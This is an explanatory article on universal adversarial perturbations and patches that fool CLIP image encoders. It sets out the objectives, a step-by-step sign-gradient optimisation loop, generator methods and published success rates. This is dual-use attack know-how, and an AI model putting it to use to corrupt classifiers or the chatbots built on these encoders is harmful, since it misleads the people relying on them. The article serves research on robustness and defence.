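# Universal adversarial perturbations and patches against CLIP zero-shot image classifiers

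## What is a universal perturbation, and what does it attack in CLIP?

A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed pattern of small pixel changes that makes an image classifier fail on most images it is added to. Researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture can make a neural network misread it. Attackers usually compute those changes separately for each picture, but they need to compute a universal perturbation only once. They can then add the same array of numbers to a photograph of a dog, a road sign or a plate of food, and the classifier will usually mislabel it.

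CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of models that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). OpenAI trained the first models on 400 million images paired with text from the web, and other groups have since trained their own versions. A user turns CLIP into a classifier by typing a list of class names. The classifier is called "zero-shot" because the model needs no further training on the task. Universal perturbations and universal patches both attack the part of CLIP that processes the image. A universal patch is a visible pattern that replaces part of every image.

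### How CLIP picks a class name

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, and training pulled the embeddings of matching images and texts towards each other. To classify, the user wraps each class name in a prompt template such as "a photo of a {class}", and the text encoder produces one embedding per sentence. The image encoder produces one embedding for the picture. The class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the picture wins. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular.)

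Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, a paper on defending CLIP, write the rule out. With image embedding $f$ and text embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_k$, class $i$ gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\cos(f, t_i)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp(\cos(f, t_j)/T)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, typically 0.01. This is a softmax: exponentiate every score, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. Neither the softmax nor the temperature affects which class wins. They do affect how sure the model appears to be, because dividing by 0.01 multiplies every difference between cosines by 100 before the exponential gets hold of it.

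An example in the instructions of OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository compares one image with three texts, "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". A small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) returns probabilities of 0.993, 0.004 and 0.003. Before rounding, the first probability is about 236 times the second. The natural logarithm of 236 is 5.46, and dividing by 100 gives 0.055, so the image's cosine similarity to "a diagram" is only about 0.055 higher than to "a dog".

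The repository doesn't list the cosines, but 0.255, 0.200 and 0.197 would reproduce its output. These values are realistic, since *CLIPScore* (2021), which uses CLIP to grade image captions, put the usual range at roughly zero to 0.4 in a footnote that *Faster Diffusion* (2023) quotes. Suppose a perturbation turns the image embedding slightly, so that its cosine with "a diagram" falls by 0.03 and its cosine with "a dog" rises by 0.03, while the text embeddings stay the same.

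| Text | Cosine, clean | Probability, clean | Cosine, attacked | Probability, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a diagram | 0.255 | 0.993 | 0.225 | 0.369 |
| a dog | 0.200 | 0.004 | 0.230 | 0.608 |
| a cat | 0.197 | 0.003 | 0.197 | 0.022 |

So a probability of 99% can come from a very small gap in similarity. Longer lists of names tend to make the gap even smaller. In the repository's other example, an image from CIFAR-100 (a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes), the top two names are "snake" at 65.31% and "turtle" at 12.29%, and the same arithmetic gives a gap of only 0.017.

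### One picture or every picture

A sample-specific perturbation exploits that margin for one image at a time. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$, within some size limit, that maximises the classifier's loss on the image's true label. The standard method is projected gradient descent, in which the attacker repeatedly computes which direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss, moves them all by a small fixed step, and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit.

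Su and Balogh ran ten such steps against an undefended ViT-B/32, changing each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255. Average accuracy over 13 datasets fell from 62.57% to 0.11%. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) sets up the same kind of attack and still describes CLIP as vulnerable to it. But the attacker needs the model's gradients, the correct label, and a new computation for every image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked for something harder: a single vector $v$ that changes the label of most natural images. Formally, $v$ has to satisfy two conditions,

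$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives to image $x$, $\mu$ is the distribution of images, $\xi$ is the size limit and $1-\delta$ is the share of images the attacker wants to affect. In this formula $\delta$ is a tolerated failure rate, but most later papers use the letter for the perturbation itself. The definition only requires a universal perturbation to work on most images, so it may fail on some.

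### How large the change may be

Without a size limit the problem is trivial, since anyone can paint a picture grey. Papers on CLIP use three kinds of limit.

The most common limit on a perturbation caps the largest change to any single pixel value. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, set this cap at ε = 12/255, following two earlier attacks on CLIP. A digital image stores each pixel as red, green and blue values between 0 and 255. The cap lets each value move up or down by at most 12 levels, or 4.7% of the full range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 108 to 132. All the pixels may change at once. The 12/255 cap is three times the one in Su and Balogh's per-image attack, a difference to consider when comparing universal results with per-image ones.

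The Euclidean limit instead caps the perturbation's total length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed a length of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale, compared with about 50,000 for a typical ImageNet image. For a 224 × 224 image, which has 150,528 numbers, that is an average (root-mean-square) change of about 5 levels per number. The attacker can distribute the change unevenly, altering a few places a lot and leaving most of the image alone.

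A patch is limited in area, but its pixels can take any value. *AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the first universal attack on CLIP, sets this limit at 0.03, which it describes as the noise percentage of each sample. If that means 3% of the area, a square patch would be about 39 × 39 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

Some of these limits are soft. In the Euclidean and patch versions of their attack, Huang and colleagues add a penalty for size to the quantity they minimise, so the optimiser can still choose a larger pattern if it does enough extra damage. Their cap of 12/255, by contrast, can't be exceeded. A success rate under a penalty means little without the final size of the pattern.

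### The ImageNet result of 2016

The experiment that introduced universal perturbations predates CLIP by more than four years, and its numbers are now out of date. It attacked six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started from a blank pattern and 10,000 training photographs, about ten per class. Their algorithm adds the current pattern to each photograph in turn and checks whether the classifier's label changes. If it doesn't, the algorithm computes the smallest additional change that moves the photograph across the classifier's decision boundary, adds that change to the pattern, and projects the result back inside the size limit. It makes several passes through the set and stops once the pattern changes the labels of a chosen share of the photographs.

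They then added the finished pattern to 50,000 validation photographs that had played no part in computing it. This is the share whose label changed:

| Size limit (0–255 scale) | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change 10 | 93.3% | 93.7% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| Euclidean length 2,000 | 85.6% | 87.0% | 90.3% | 84.5% | 82.0% | 88.5% |

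On CaffeNet, random noise of the same strength, a Euclidean length of 2,000, changed only 10% of the labels. A pattern computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, still changed over 30% of the labels on unseen images. Patterns also transferred between networks to some degree. The one computed on VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five.

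Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explained universal perturbations geometrically. Each image has a shortest direction out of its current class, and they found that these directions resemble each other far more than chance would allow. A random vector built only from the 100 strongest shared directions changed nearly 38% of labels. The perturbed images were mostly assigned a few "dominant" labels, although the algorithm was not designed to favour them.

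### What CLIP changes

An ImageNet network has its 1,000 labels built into its last layer, so the attacker knows the decision boundaries and can push images across them. In a CLIP classifier, the text encoder generates the weights from whatever class names the user types. The boundaries don't exist until then, and the next user may type a completely different list.

This takes away the attacker's obvious objective, since without labels there is no classification loss to maximise. Huang and colleagues get around the problem by leaving the names out. They look for a pattern that makes the embedding of the attacked image as dissimilar as possible from the embedding of the same image when clean:

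$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)\big], \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

(The subscript ∞ denotes the largest single change.) The idea is that moving an image's embedding far enough will cause a wrong classification with almost any list of class names. This isn't guaranteed, because with three very different names, the embedding can move a fair way and still be closest to the right one.

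The other difference is that one encoder serves many tasks. The image encoder that sorts photographs by class name also ranks them for text search, and developers have built it into chatbots that accept pictures. For example, the open model LLaVA-7B uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14 image encoder. An attacker who corrupts the embedding therefore attacks all of these uses at once, possibly without intending to.

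### Counting success

Papers report an "attack success rate", and they do not all mean the same thing by it. Huang and colleagues define it as the share of clean performance that the attack destroys:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{attacked}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

For a classifier, $s$ is accuracy. The older ImageNet work used the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was right.

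The same attack can be reported with three different figures. If CLIP labels 60 of 100 images correctly and only 15 of those remain correct under the perturbation, the attack success rate is (60 − 15)/60, or 75%. The fooling rate also counts images that switch from one wrong label to another. If 35 of the 40 images that CLIP originally got wrong do so, the fooling rate is (45 + 35)/100, or 80%. Some papers instead report the drop in accuracy, which here is 45 percentage points.

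The choice of metric changes published figures just as much. Zhou and colleagues define success rate as the plain drop in accuracy, and fooling rate as the percentage of all test images that the attacked classifier gets wrong. For a CIFAR-10 classifier built on CLIP's ResNet50 encoder, they report a success rate of 65.01 and a fooling rate of 89.73. These figures imply that accuracy fell from about 75% to about 10%, which is a success rate of roughly 86% by Huang and colleagues' definition. A reader who compared the 65 with an 86 from another paper would think the second attack was much stronger.

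The relative measure makes sense for CLIP because its clean accuracy varies so much between datasets. Su and Balogh measured 96.40% for ViT-B/32 on STL10, a set of ten everyday categories, but 15.25% on Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken. An attack that reduces accuracy on Country211 to zero lowers it by only about 15 points. However, the relative measure makes small changes in accuracy look large when clean accuracy is low. It can also be negative, if CLIP classifies the perturbed images more accurately than the clean ones.

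The success rate also has a practical ceiling. If a perturbation makes CLIP give every image the same label, CLIP is still right a tenth of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. ViT-B/32's clean accuracy there is 85.12%, so a fall to 10% gives a success rate of 88%. The same collapse on CIFAR-100 would give 98%, so these two scores may describe the same degree of failure.

### What the attacker holds

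How impressive a success rate is also depends on what the attacker has access to. In the easiest setting, called white-box, the attacker has the victim model and can compute gradients through it. Su and Balogh achieved their near-total success rate in this setting.

Zhou and colleagues assume somewhat less and call their setting "quasi-black-box". Their attacker has downloaded or bought the pre-trained encoder but does not know the victim's task, the downstream data, or the data used to pre-train the encoder. The victim may train a new final layer but not retrain the encoder. Zhou and colleagues defend this last assumption by arguing that people choose CLIP precisely to avoid retraining it, which is plausible for small users.

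This concession is smaller than its name suggests for a zero-shot classifier, which adds no new final layer. If the victim runs a public CLIP model as released, the parent encoder is the victim's encoder, and only the class names and prompt template remain hidden.

Huang and colleagues use a stricter black-box setting, in which the attacker has no access to any encoder the victim uses, including the parent version. By that standard, they reclassify AdvCLIP as a white-box attack. The attacker must optimise the pattern on other CLIP models, known as surrogates, and hope that it transfers. An attacker could instead send the victim thousands of queries and learn from the answers, but that costs money and looks suspicious. In their main tests, none of the nine victim encoders was among the surrogates.

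## How is one perturbation optimised for all images at once?

An attacker finds a universal perturbation much as an engineer trains a neural network, by making many small corrections that improve an average score. The corrections change the perturbation's 150,528 numbers, while the network's weights stay fixed. The effect of the finished perturbation depends mainly on which score the attacker chooses.

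### What the attacker minimises or maximises

The untargeted objective from the previous section averages over all images. In practice, the attacker works with a batch of $B$ images at a time and minimises

$$L_{\text{untargeted}}(\delta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\cos\big(f(x_b+\delta),\, f(x_b)\big),$$

where $f$ is the image encoder and $\delta$ is the pattern. An attacker who wants CLIP to see one particular thing in every image replaces the clean embedding with $t^*$, the embedding of a chosen text, and maximises

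$$L_{\text{targeted}}(\delta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\cos\big(f(x_b+\delta),\, t^*\big).$$

Huang and colleagues optimise patterns for ten such texts, one of which describes a great white shark flying over a bridge. The text encoder has to run only once per target, because $t^*$ never changes.

The untargeted similarity is exactly 1 before the attack and has a long way to fall. The targeted similarity starts much lower but doesn't have to rise far; in the earlier diagram example, a text with a cosine of 0.26 would have scored higher than every name on the list.

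*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes the existing universal attacks on pre-trained encoders as untargeted. That seems to overlook Huang and colleagues' targeted patterns of 2025, but CLIP does make targeting unusually easy because it has a text encoder that can turn a sentence into a target, which an encoder trained on images alone lacks.

Both objectives differ from the usual way of attacking a classifier, which is to maximise its cross-entropy loss. For CLIP, that means fixing a list of $K$ class names with text embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_K$ and maximising

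$$L_{\text{class list}}(\delta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log p_{y_b}(x_b+\delta),$$

where $p_{y_b}$ is the softmax probability that CLIP gives to $y_b$, the correct class of image $b$. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) uses the same loss for defence, minimising it to fine-tune the image encoder. The loss also has a targeted form. In *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023), the attacker minimises the loss of one chosen class over all images, and the resulting pattern serves as a trigger for poisoning another model's training data.

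### Why a class list ties the attack to a vocabulary

Once the prompts are fixed, as *Robust CLIP* (2024) sets out, the image encoder defines an ordinary classifier whose scores are the cosines with those $K$ texts. The class-list objective depends on the image only through these scores. Its derivative for a single image makes this plain:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial\cos(f, t_k)} = \frac{p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]}{T},$$

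where $T$ is the temperature and $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct name and 0 for every other name.

The diagram's clean probabilities are 0.993 for "a diagram", 0.004 for "a dog" and 0.003 for "a cat". At a temperature of 0.01, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the three similarities are −0.7, +0.4 and +0.3, so the attacker raises the loss by pushing the image away from "a diagram" and towards "a dog" and "a cat". The formula has no term for other labels that the next user might type, such as "a blueprint".

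Some of the damage would still carry over to other class names, because related words have similar embeddings. But ten class names give only ten cosines, while a ViT-B/32 embedding has 512 numbers. The embedding can move in hundreds of independent directions without changing any of the ten cosines, and the class-list objective does not reward those movements. An attack optimised on 1,000 varied names would depend less on the particular names used.

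Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, which is a problem when one pattern must work on many images, because an attacker could in principle send the average loss to infinity by misclassifying a single image very badly. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) therefore caps each image's loss. Its attack on the ImageNet network Inception-V3 was more effective with a cap of 9 than with no cap. In CLIP, with a temperature of 0.01, an image's loss reaches about 9 when the correct class name's cosine similarity is 0.09 below the highest. The untargeted and targeted cosine objectives need no cap, since a cosine always lies between −1 and 1.

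### Why images alone are enough

The untargeted objective needs no labels or captions because it uses the encoder's output on the clean image as the reference.

A class-list attack can also work without human labels if the attacker treats the model's own prediction as the correct answer. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) does this for ImageNet classifiers. CLIP, however, can't make a prediction until someone supplies the class names.

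The attacker has a wide choice of surrogate images. When Huang and colleagues replaced ImageNet with MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, their attack's average success rate in zero-shot classification fell only from 69.2% to 65.4%. The untargeted objective doesn't use MSCOCO's captions.

The drawback is that the attacker no longer optimises directly for misclassification. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* that even a large perturbation may only move an image within the region of its own class.

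### The loop, step by step

Huang and colleagues start from a random pattern and repeat the following steps, shown here for one encoder and the untargeted objective:

1. Draw a random batch of images from the surrogate dataset.
2. Add the current pattern to every image in the batch.
3. Run the clean and the perturbed versions through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair and average over the batch.
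5. Compute the gradient of that average, which gives, for each of the 150,528 numbers in the pattern, how fast the similarity would rise if that number rose.
6. Keep only the sign of each gradient value and move each number by one fixed step in the opposite direction.
7. Cut back any number that now exceeds the perturbation budget.

In symbols, with step size $\eta$ and budget $\epsilon$, one round is

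$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta - \eta\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L_{\text{untargeted}})\big).$$

For the targeted objective, the minus sign before $\eta$ becomes a plus.

The pattern needs a random start. If it started blank, every perturbed embedding would equal its clean counterpart and the cosine would be at its maximum of 1. The slope there is zero, so its sign would be zero too and the pattern would never change. Class-list attacks don't have this problem, and Liu and colleagues start theirs from zero.

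Huang and colleagues use a budget of 12/255, a step size of 0.5/255 and a batch size of 1,024, and make one pass through ImageNet at a resolution of 224 × 224. ImageNet's standard training set has 1,281,167 photographs, so one pass takes about 1,250 steps. Each number in the pattern can move from −12/255 to +12/255 in 48 steps, so one pass is long enough to cross that range about 26 times and doesn't prevent any number from reaching its limit.

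This example shows the steps for one number in the perturbation, the change to the red value of one pixel. Suppose the change is currently +11.7 levels out of 255 and the pixel's red value in one photograph is 120. The gradients in this example are invented.

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the red value before the step | +11.7 | +12.0 |
| Gradient of the average similarity | −0.0030 | +0.0001 |
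| Sign of the gradient | −1 | +1 |
| After a step of 0.5 against the sign | +12.2 | +11.5 |
| After clipping to ±12 | +12.0 | +11.5 |
| Red value in the perturbed photograph | 132.0 | 131.5 |

In the first step, a higher red value would lower the similarity, so the number goes up, and clipping removes the 0.2 by which it exceeds the limit. In the second step, the gradient is 30 times smaller, but the number still moves back by the full 0.5.

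The perturbed image's pixel values also have to stay within the valid range. A red value of 250 can't rise by 12, because the scale ends at 255. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) clips each perturbed image to this range before the classifier receives it, which removes part of the pattern in very bright and very dark areas.

Even with a single surrogate encoder, the plain loop produced a pattern that removed 48.4% of the clean accuracy on average when Huang and colleagues tested it on nine other CLIP encoders and eight datasets. Their full attack also averages the loss over several surrogates.

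### What averaging does to the gradient

The gradient of an average loss is the average of the individual gradients, so each image in the batch affects the update to every number in the pattern, some more strongly than others. One photograph's gradient may favour a particular change in the top left corner because a dog's ear is there, while the next photograph has sky in that corner and its gradient favours a different change. Averaging mostly cancels these image-specific changes and keeps the changes that most images share.

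Suppose that, for one number in the pattern, each image's gradient is the sum of a shared part, equal to 1, and a random part with a typical size of 10. If the random parts are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, a single image's gradient has the same sign as the shared part only 54% of the time. Averaging over 1,024 images shrinks the random part by a factor of √1,024 = 32, to about 0.3, so the average has the right sign more than 99.9% of the time.

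If the loop finds what images have in common, the pattern should also work on images not used in training. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet classifiers, using a class-list loss and 5,000 training photographs. On unseen photographs, Inception-V1's accuracy was 69.7% without the pattern and 19.8% with it. On the training photographs, the pattern cut accuracy to 17.2%.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared the loop with the 2016 algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which solves a small optimisation problem for one photograph at a time. After ten passes, the older algorithm had cut accuracy on unseen photographs only to 40.7% and had taken 9,856 seconds, compared with 482 for the loop. They also found that the attack on Inception-V3 improved sharply once there were more training photographs than classes.

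Taking the sign discards the size of each gradient value, and this can do harm. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two successive gradients at four places in a pattern:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, first batch | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Gradient, second batch | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Sum of the gradients | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
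| Sum of the signs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Places 1 and 4 have by far the strongest gradients overall, but they are the only places where the pattern doesn't change, because a tiny opposing value in one batch has cancelled a large value in the other.

Larger batches make this rarer because successive gradients agree more often. But Liu and colleagues found that very large batches also produced patterns that worked less well on new images and networks. They attribute this to sharp optima, meaning patterns that score well on the training images but lose much of their effect when the images or the network change slightly. They instead take many trial steps with small batches, add up the raw gradients, and use the sign of the sum to update the real pattern once. With a budget of 10/255, this changed 95.93% of predicted labels on average over five ImageNet networks, slightly more than the 94.88% reached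 by the best earlier method in their comparison.

Huang and colleagues use a batch of 1,024, about four times the 250 that Liu and colleagues use for each real step. A batch that size should largely prevent the cancelling. It is unclear whether it is large enough to cause the other problem in CLIP, since Liu and colleagues tested only ordinary classifiers.

Taking the sign of the gradient is also probably not what makes the loop work. Shafahi and colleagues ran four update rules against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.2% clean accuracy. Plain gradient steps cut its accuracy to 42.56%, and sign steps cut it to 13.79%. Momentum, which adds a running average of earlier gradients to each step and doesn't use the sign, did slightly better than sign steps, at 13.08%. Adam, which rescales each number's step by the size of its recent gradients, reached 13.30%. Plain steps probably did worse because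 they were too small at the chosen step size. Huang and colleagues use Adam for patches and for patterns with a Euclidean penalty.

An attacker can also average over distortions of the images. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) optimises a universal perturbation on a CLIP surrogate. It randomly rotates, scales, shifts and flips each perturbed image, and blanks out three randomly placed rectangles, before passing the image to the encoder. A pattern that relies on one small detail in one place does badly under these distortions, so the optimisation favours patterns that work across the whole image.

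### Fitting the pattern to another resolution

A pattern of 224 × 224 pixels doesn't fit a model that takes larger images, so Huang and colleagues stretch it instead of optimising a new one. They use interpolation, which fills in the new pixels from their neighbours. They do this for two chatbots built on CLIP-type encoders: BLIP2, which takes 364 × 364 images, and MiniGPT4-v2, which takes 448 × 448.

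Linear interpolation makes each new value a weighted average of nearby old ones, so the stretched pattern can't exceed the budget. But stretching weakens the finest detail, because the new value halfway between a pixel at +12 and a neighbour at −12 is 0. It also makes the texture coarser relative to the encoder's grid. MiniGPT4-v2's encoder cuts an image into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, and at 448 × 448 each square contains a piece of the pattern that covered only 7 × 7 pixels before stretching. These changes could affect whether the perturbation works, so it needs testing at each new resolution.

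### Training a generator to produce the pattern

The attacker can also train a second neural network, called a generator, to output the pattern. Hayes and Danezis (*Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, 2017) and Poursaeed and colleagues each developed this idea for ordinary image classifiers.

Poursaeed and colleagues draw one array of random noise, $z$, and keep it fixed. The generator $G$, with weights $\Theta$, turns this noise into an array the size of an image, which they scale down if it exceeds the budget:

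$$\delta = G_\Theta(z)\cdot\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\epsilon}{\|G_\Theta(z)\|_\infty}\right).$$

As in the loop above, the attacker adds $\delta$ to a batch of images, runs the classifier and computes the loss. The attacker then backpropagates through $\delta$ to the generator's weights $\Theta$ and updates those instead of the pixels. After training, the attacker runs the generator one last time and saves the pattern, and no longer needs the generator.

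Since the noise never changes, the generator only has to produce one pattern. It stores the pattern's 150,528 numbers indirectly, so any advantage over storing them directly must come from how training changes them. One generator weight affects many pixels, so each update changes whole areas together, whereas the sign loop changes each number separately. *NAG* (2017) instead trains a generator on many random noise vectors, so that each new vector yields a different universal perturbation for the same classifier.

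Zhou and colleagues, who also developed AdvCLIP, extended the generator approach to encoders that output only embeddings. Their attack, AdvEncoder, feeds fixed noise to a generator and trains it with a three-term loss. The first term pushes the perturbed embedding away from the clean one. The second rewards changes to the image's fine texture, on the theory that networks rely heavily on texture. This term is meant to make up for the missing labels. The third keeps the pattern small. They tested the attack on 14 encoders trained on images alone. With CIFAR-10 as both the surrogate dataset and the victim's task, success rates ranged from 57% to 94%. Universal attacks on CLIP can add loss terms based on how CLIP matches images with texts.

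The evidence for generators is mixed. With a Euclidean limit of 2,000, Poursaeed and colleagues' generator changed 93.9% of the labels on VGG-16, against 90.3% for the 2016 algorithm, but only 79.5% on ResNet-152, against 88.5%. Later methods that optimise the pixels directly have done better. In the VGG-16 figures that Liu and colleagues collected from the original papers, Poursaeed and colleagues' generator changed 83.7% of labels and *NAG*'s changed 77.6%. Cos-UAP, a direct method with a cosine-similarity loss, changed 97.4%, and Liu and colleagues' own direct method changed 98.4%. Based on these results, which cover a single ImageNet network, an attacker who needs only one pattern has little reason to train a generator.

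## Do attacks designed for CLIP's image-text matching work better?

On average they work only slightly better, at least in the broadest test of them on zero-shot classification. The plain attack of the previous section uses only the image encoder. CLIP learned by matching images with texts, so several research groups have built attacks meant to break the match itself. When Huang and colleagues compared universal perturbations on nine victim encoders, the best specialised attack removed 51.6% of clean accuracy and the plain one removed 48.4%.

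The papers that introduced the specialised attacks report much higher numbers, but mostly for image-text retrieval rather than zero-shot classification. Some of those numbers depend on changing the text as well as the image.

### Pushing an image away from its caption

Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *One Perturbation is Enough*, set out to undo CLIP's training with the technique that produced it, contrastive learning. Their attack, C-PGC, pushes matching images and texts apart and pulls non-matching ones together. For each training image it takes the true captions, with embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_M$. It also draws a random batch of other images' captions and picks the set that lies farthest from the image, with embeddings $t'_1, \dots, t'_K$. It then minimises

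$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = \log\frac{\sum_{j} s(x+\delta, t_j)}{\sum_{j} s(x+\delta, t_j) + \sum_{j} s(x+\delta, t'_j)}, \qquad s(x,t) = \exp\!\big(\cos(f(x), t)/0.1\big).$$

The full version also sums over resized and noisy copies of the image. The fraction is the share of a softmax that goes to the true captions. If one true caption has a cosine of 0.30 and one false caption has a cosine of 0.10, the true caption's share is 88%. If the pattern lowers the first to 0.15 and raises the second to 0.20, the share drops to 38%.

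This is similar to the class-list loss, but with captions instead of class names. Because the captions change at every step, the pattern should depend less on any particular list.

C-PGC adds a second term, weighted 0.1, that rewards Euclidean distance between the attacked and clean embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so this term rewards the same thing as the plain objective.

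A generator produces the pattern from a fixed 3 × 3 array of noise. Extra layers feed it the embedding of the current image's captions, so the pattern varies from image to image during training. The published pseudocode returns the pattern from the final step, which the attacker then uses for every image. Fang and colleagues trained the generator for 40 passes over 30,000 captioned images, with a budget of 12/255. The attack was much weaker at 4/255 and little stronger at 16/255.

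They also train a matching generator for text. It produces a single word, which the attacker substitutes in every sentence for the word that contributes most to the sentence's embedding.

### Other ways to use the match

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (2024) introduced ETU, which optimises the pixels directly and does not change the text. ETU is designed to make individual regions of the pattern effective as well as the whole, and it mixes its training examples to make them more varied. It runs for 100 iterations with batches of 16, again at 12/255.

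ETU measures the difference between embeddings with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. An embedding isn't a distribution, and the usual remedy is to apply a softmax to its numbers. If ETU does this to embeddings of length 1, the result is less exotic than it looks. In an embedding of 512 numbers, a typical number is only about 0.04, so the softmax is almost flat and

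$$\text{KL} \approx \frac{\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|^2}{2\cdot 512} = \frac{1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)}{512}.$$

The constant 1/512 doesn't affect an update that uses only the gradient's sign. Under these assumptions, the image part of ETU's loss would move the pattern in nearly the same direction as the plain cosine would.

*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) presents HRA, a later attack by the same three researchers. Its image loss has two KL terms, one for the distance from the clean image and one for the distance from the caption. The novelty is in the update rule, which combines the current gradient with the previous one (weight 0.9) and the average gradient over the next few steps (weight 0.1). The paper's equation adds this average, but its pseudocode subtracts it. For the text, HRA searches the training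 captions for words that disturb many sentences when substituted into them.

DO-UAP, from *Efficient and Effective Universal Adversarial Attack* (2024), drops the generator to save computing time. According to the paper's abstract, it achieves high attack performance with much less computation. Huang and colleagues describe DO-UAP as an efficient version of C-PGC.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models*, attribute poor transfer between models to losses that treat images and texts symmetrically or compare whole distributions, as KL does. Their ARG-Attack combines a cosine loss that makes the image embedding drift, a loss that draws the attacked embeddings towards one shared centre, and a loss that disrupts the matching of images with texts. The second loss is interesting because it moves all the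 images towards the same point, whereas the plain objective only moves each image away from its original position, in any direction.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) present Doubly-UAP in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*. They object that most attacks target only the encoder's final embedding and so treat the encoder as a uniform attack surface. Doubly-UAP was designed to attack chatbots that accept images. Huang and colleagues class it as a white-box attack that doesn't transfer to other models, which makes it hard to compare with the others.

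### What one changed word does to the scores

In retrieval, the model must find the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption. The attack succeeds when it changes a correct top result to a wrong one.

C-PGC's average success rate is nearly 90% on the models used to train it, but lower on other models. Fang and colleagues optimised C-PGC and ETU on a CLIP vision transformer, then tested them on a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder. The task was to retrieve captions from Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs. C-PGC succeeded 66.1% of the time and ETU 57.5%, but C-PGC, unlike ETU, also changed a word in each caption.

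That word matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues ran HRA with the image pattern only, with the word only, and with both, using OpenAI's ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. These are the success rates in retrieving captions for Flickr30K images, on four CLIP encoders that the attack had not used:

| Victim encoder | ETU, image only | HRA, image only | HRA, word only | HRA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 56.8% | 67.4% | 40.5% | 76.6% |
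| ResNet101 | 52.5% | 65.5% | 41.6% | 77.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 22.6% | 28.3% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 20.9% | 36.8% | 32.0% | 61.8% |
| Average | 38.2% | 49.5% | 38.9% | 67.7% |

Swapping one word in the text, without changing any image, does as much damage as ETU's image pattern. When the task is to find an image for a given caption, the word swap alone succeeds 62% to 75% of the time on these four encoders. This is unsurprising because the caption is the query, and the attacker has changed it.

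None of this helps against a zero-shot classifier, where the user writes all the text and the attacker controls only the image. Only the two image-only columns apply to that setting, and counting just those lowers HRA's average from 67.7% to 49.5%.

HRA is still ahead of ETU by 11 points on that basis, but it does worse than ETU on its own surrogate (80.5% against 88.5%). Both results are what one would expect if HRA fits its surrogate less closely. The improvement seems to come largely from the optimiser. With the word attack switched on, HRA averaged 53.7% on the four encoders without its special momentum, 63.8% with ordinary momentum and 67.7% with the look-ahead version. Two extra look-ahead steps raised the training time from 229 to 553 seconds.

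Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because the paper reports two different figures for the full attack on its own surrogate, 90.55% in the main comparison and 99.05% in the ablation.

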